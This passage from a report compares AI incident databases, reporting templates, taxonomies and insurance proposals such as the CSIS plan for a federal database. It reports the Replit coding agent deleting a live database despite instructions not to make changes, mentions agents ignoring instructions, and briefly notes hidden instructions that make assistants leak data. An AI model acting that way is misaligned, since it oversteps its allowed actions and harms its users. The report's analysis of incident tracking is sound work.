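At the OECD's request, the standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning the framework into an international standard, with a target date of October 2027. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements that is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's fields. But the draft defines an incident more broadly, as an event that "results or can result in harm", and includes some near misses, which the OECD counts as hazards. Two countries could therefore fill in almost the same form and publish different totals. The draft also doesn't specify who must report which events, or to whom.

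A shared severity scale would matter more if it were used to make decisions. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria for when an incident needs international coordination, and leaves each country to respond under its own laws.

### Reports that change as facts emerge

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that allows for how little people know just after an incident. A reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, then files follow-up reports and a final one. The body that receives the first report gives it a reference number, which the reporter includes in the later ones. The AIID's conflicting dates for the Workday case would be less confusing if its editors had marked the earlier one as an estimate.

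The number only partly helps with counting. It connects reports from people who know the number, but two victims who report the same failure independently would receive two numbers.

For severity, the template has fields for economic damage and for the numbers of users and non-users affected. These are more useful than a grade because readers can apply their own thresholds. They are also harder to fill in, and in many early reports they would presumably be "unknown".

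The template has separate dates for an incident's start, detection and end. Sidhu and colleagues criticise the European Commission's form for leaving "end date" undefined, and define it as the date when the system returned to normal functioning. That definition works for a faulty heating controller but not for the Arup fraud, because the deepfake software functioned normally throughout.

### Defining the question before counting

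Mengesha and colleagues propose changing how researchers search the databases rather than changing the databases themselves. Their SORT framework has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. They modelled it on PICO, which doctors use to frame questions about medical evidence.

A researcher studying coding agents that disobey instructions could ask, "Among software projects (subject) that give an AI agent access to live data (opportunity), how many per calendar year (timeframe) lose data because the agent ignored an instruction (risk event)?" The question determines which cases that study includes. It also sets the counting unit, here a project that lost data, regardless of how many customers or news articles were involved. Another researcher could count deletions or customers instead, and readers would see the difference in the wording of the question.

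A language model then sorts a database's records into full and partial matches. A record of an agent that deleted data it had not been told to leave alone would be a partial match. Many partial matches and few full ones may mean that the question is too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of human assessors for two questions and found them similar, but they consider the test too small to be statistically meaningful.

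SORT can't supply facts that a record lacks. The question about coding agents is useless if journalists don't report what the agent had been told. Two databases can also give different results for the same question, as the search for chatbots and self-harm showed. With SORT, it is clear that the difference comes from the sources or the matching, because the question is the same.

### Required fields on how an agent failed

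The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues run, changes the categories most. Every record must have an entry for how the failure began, how much autonomy the agent had and what safeguards existed, even if the entry is "unknown", and must include a source and a word-for-word quotation as evidence. One field separates real harm from a demonstration. Another records whether the agent acted, was the target of an attack, produced output that a person acted on, or only gave a researcher a response.

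The registry also has unusually clear counting rules. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. A malware campaign counts as one record, no matter how many victims it has. A software weakness and a later attack that exploits it count as separate records if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of real harm.

These rules suit a narrow subject. The registry excludes deepfakes and conventional software that ranks job applicants, so it would reject both the Arup fraud and the Workday case. A required field can also remain empty. The sources don't reveal whether safeguards worked in 390 of the 487 cases, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

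Ezell and colleagues propose filling such gaps by having developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. These records are the most direct way to learn why an agent acted as it did. But the logs can contain users' private information, so much of this evidence could never go into a public database.

### One event in separate fields

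A crosswalk is a table that maps one scheme's categories to another's. The one below uses the Replit agent's deletion of a production database as its example. The second column contains only what public accounts support, and the third contains labels that people could derive from those facts. The legal and insurance labels are inferences, since no lawsuit or insurance claim appears to be public.

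| Field | What the record stores | Labels that users could derive | Where one-to-one translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | In July 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes | Incident (AIID, OECD, Agent Incident Registry); probably not reportable under SB 53's terms | The same facts pass some admission tests and fail another |
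| Failure mechanism | The agent ran several commands without approval for each; its reasons are unknown | "Semi-autonomous" (Agent Incident Registry); either lack of capability or AI pursuing its own goals (MIT) | MIT's label depends on the missing reason |
| Harm | Loss of data; cost unknown | Economic or property harm (OECD) | General liability insurers often don't treat data as property |
| People affected | The user; number of others unknown | One incident (AIID); one or more claimants (court) | One record can match many claims |
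| Legal claims | None known | Negligence or breach of contract | The answer depends on Replit's terms of service |
| Policy lines | No claim known | Replit's errors and omissions policy, or the user's cyber policy | The answer depends on each policy's wording |

If Replit's logs later showed that the agent had lost track of the code freeze, an editor would add that reason, and anyone using MIT's labels could then choose "lack of capability". The OECD's harm label would stay the same, and the insurer's decision might too.

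Suppose instead that the user had restored everything from a backup before the loss caused any trouble. The harm field would change, and the OECD might classify the event as a hazard instead of an incident, but the failure mechanism would be the same. If the database had stored only the labels "lack of capability" and "property harm", nobody could make either correction without returning to the original reports.

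Storing records this way is technically possible. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-readable vocabulary with separate entries for the source of a risk, its direct consequence and its effect on people. The paper applies the vocabulary to two AIAAIC incidents, one involving Uber's facial checks on drivers and the other a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence.

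Translating a label from one scheme to another sometimes requires a fact that neither label contains. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor points out that misuse of a hosted model is a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. A crosswalk that translated all misuse as a security incident would therefore be wrong for models that were not supposed to refuse.

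Counts are harder to translate than labels. If the agent had deleted the databases of 20 customers in one night, the AIID might have one record, the courts 20 claims and Replit's insurer one loss. A crosswalk would have to link these individual records as well as list matching categories.

Separating facts from labels doesn't make a record neutral, because somebody still has to choose which facts to include. For example, an alignment researcher would consider it essential to record that an AI system was instructed not to make changes, but an insurer's claims handler might leave that out.

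### Whether several taxonomies are a problem

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies can be useful because each answers a different question. They think conflicting definitions cause more trouble, because a definition determines what people are legally required to do. The Replit case supports this view. One record can include both MIT's label for the cause and the OECD's label for the harm without conflict, but a developer that operates in California and the EU has to work out separately whether each law requires a report.

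The argument is too simple, however, because categories can also create obligations. The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines, for example, depend on the type of harm, so regulators and companies need to agree on that as well as the definition of an incident. In insurance, the category of a loss can determine whether any policy covers it.

Conflicting definitions can also be harmless. The AIID and the OECD could keep disagreeing about near misses if both recorded whether harm occurred and, if not, what prevented it, since a researcher could then apply either definition to both sets of records. Conflicts matter most when a duty or a payment depends on the label. In those cases, the authorities need to reconcile their rules or at least base them on the same recorded facts.

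Having many taxonomies also leaves less effort for completing each one. Two sets of labels that each cover a different quarter of the records are less useful for comparisons than one set that covers half.

### A federal database on the aviation model

Better forms help only if companies fill them in. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a two-track incident database at NIST. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the research, and the paper also recommends such verification.

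The voluntary track would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and people who file them get limited protection from enforcement action. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of near-miss reports every year. The mandatory track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would probably need a new law.

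The CSIS proposal would mostly change how many events reach a database. It leaves Congress to set the criteria for severe incidents and has no rule for counting repeated failures. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a suggestion to require reporting of any high-consequence event, including deaths. A death linked to a companion chatbot would have to be reported under that rule but might not under CSIS's. The Federation of American Scientists would have a US reporting hub start with the OECD's definitions, which would at least avoid adding another set.

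CSIS expects the database to let actuaries estimate how often losses occur. The aviation system is a poor precedent for that. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA merges multiple reports of one event but warns against using the reports to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. People choose whether to report, so the number of reports depends partly on their willingness. A voluntary AI database could show insurers which failures happen and how, but not how common they are.

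Anonymity also prevents anyone from matching a report to a lawsuit or an AIID record. NIST could reduce duplication by merging reports of the same incident before deleting the names.

### Why companies and insurers hold back

A company that reports a fault may be giving evidence to people who sue it, and would struggle to argue later that a repeat was unforeseeable. CSIS suggests that Congress protect reports from freedom of information requests and from discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. If that protection extended to the underlying logs, victims would find it even harder to prove their claims. Congress could avoid this by protecting the reports but leaving the logs available to courts.

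Some of the new insurance exclusions apply even to an alleged use of AI, so a company that described a loss as an AI incident on a government form might also give its insurer a reason not to pay.

Confidential settlements leave gaps that no schema can fill. The OECD's form lets reporters quantify harm by the compensation paid, but a company bound to secrecy would have to leave that field blank. A severity ranking based on compensation would then include only court awards and public settlements. A database could accept broad ranges instead of exact sums, though readers would probably recognise a well-known case without names.

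Insurers have their own reason to keep claims data secret, since it helps them price risks better than their competitors. They may also have less data to share than outsiders assume. CSIS cites a Lloyd's Market Association survey in which insurers described themselves as "remote to insureds' use of AI". They collect little information about it when they sell a policy. Before they could pool useful data, their staff would have to start asking whether AI played a part in each loss.

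The work and money required limit every proposal. A second person checked all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, but the OECD's monitor adds about that many in three weeks. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider mandatory reporting would burden authorities as well as companies, especially if officials have to read each report. CSIS calls its database the cheapest of its four recommendations, but the other three include a federal backstop for catastrophic losses.

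### What cyber insurance shows about shared data

Insurers began excluding some cyber losses in the late 1990s, and a market for separate cyber policies developed in the 2010s. CSIS estimates that this market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had no reliable way to verify their customers' security and could do little to reduce the risk they were charging for.

CSIS cites two opposing views of what this means for AI. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the history of cyber insurance, conclude that regulators should require standardised AI incident data instead of waiting for insurers to produce it. Both could be right, because insurers can sell policies profitably without making their records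 comparable with anyone else's.

Lloyd's made insurance policies easier to classify by requiring them to state whether they cover cyber losses. CSIS wants a deadline for similar declarations on AI. These declarations would make it much easier to complete the policy field in a crosswalk, although some insurers would respond by excluding AI.

CSIS also argues that companies can share AI incidents more safely than cyber incidents, because a report of an invented medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of ordinary errors, but attackers could copy hidden instructions that make an AI assistant leak data. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, nevertheless advises governments to start with AI security incidents. If they stopped there, they would miss failures that involve no attacker, such as the Replit deletion.

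Shared cyber data has its own biases. Kumar and colleagues cite a public database of security breaches whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents, since companies report what the law requires. CSIS's mandatory reporting track could have the same effect on AI records. If only hospitals and infrastructure operators had to report severe failures, their AI would appear more dangerous than AI in other sectors.
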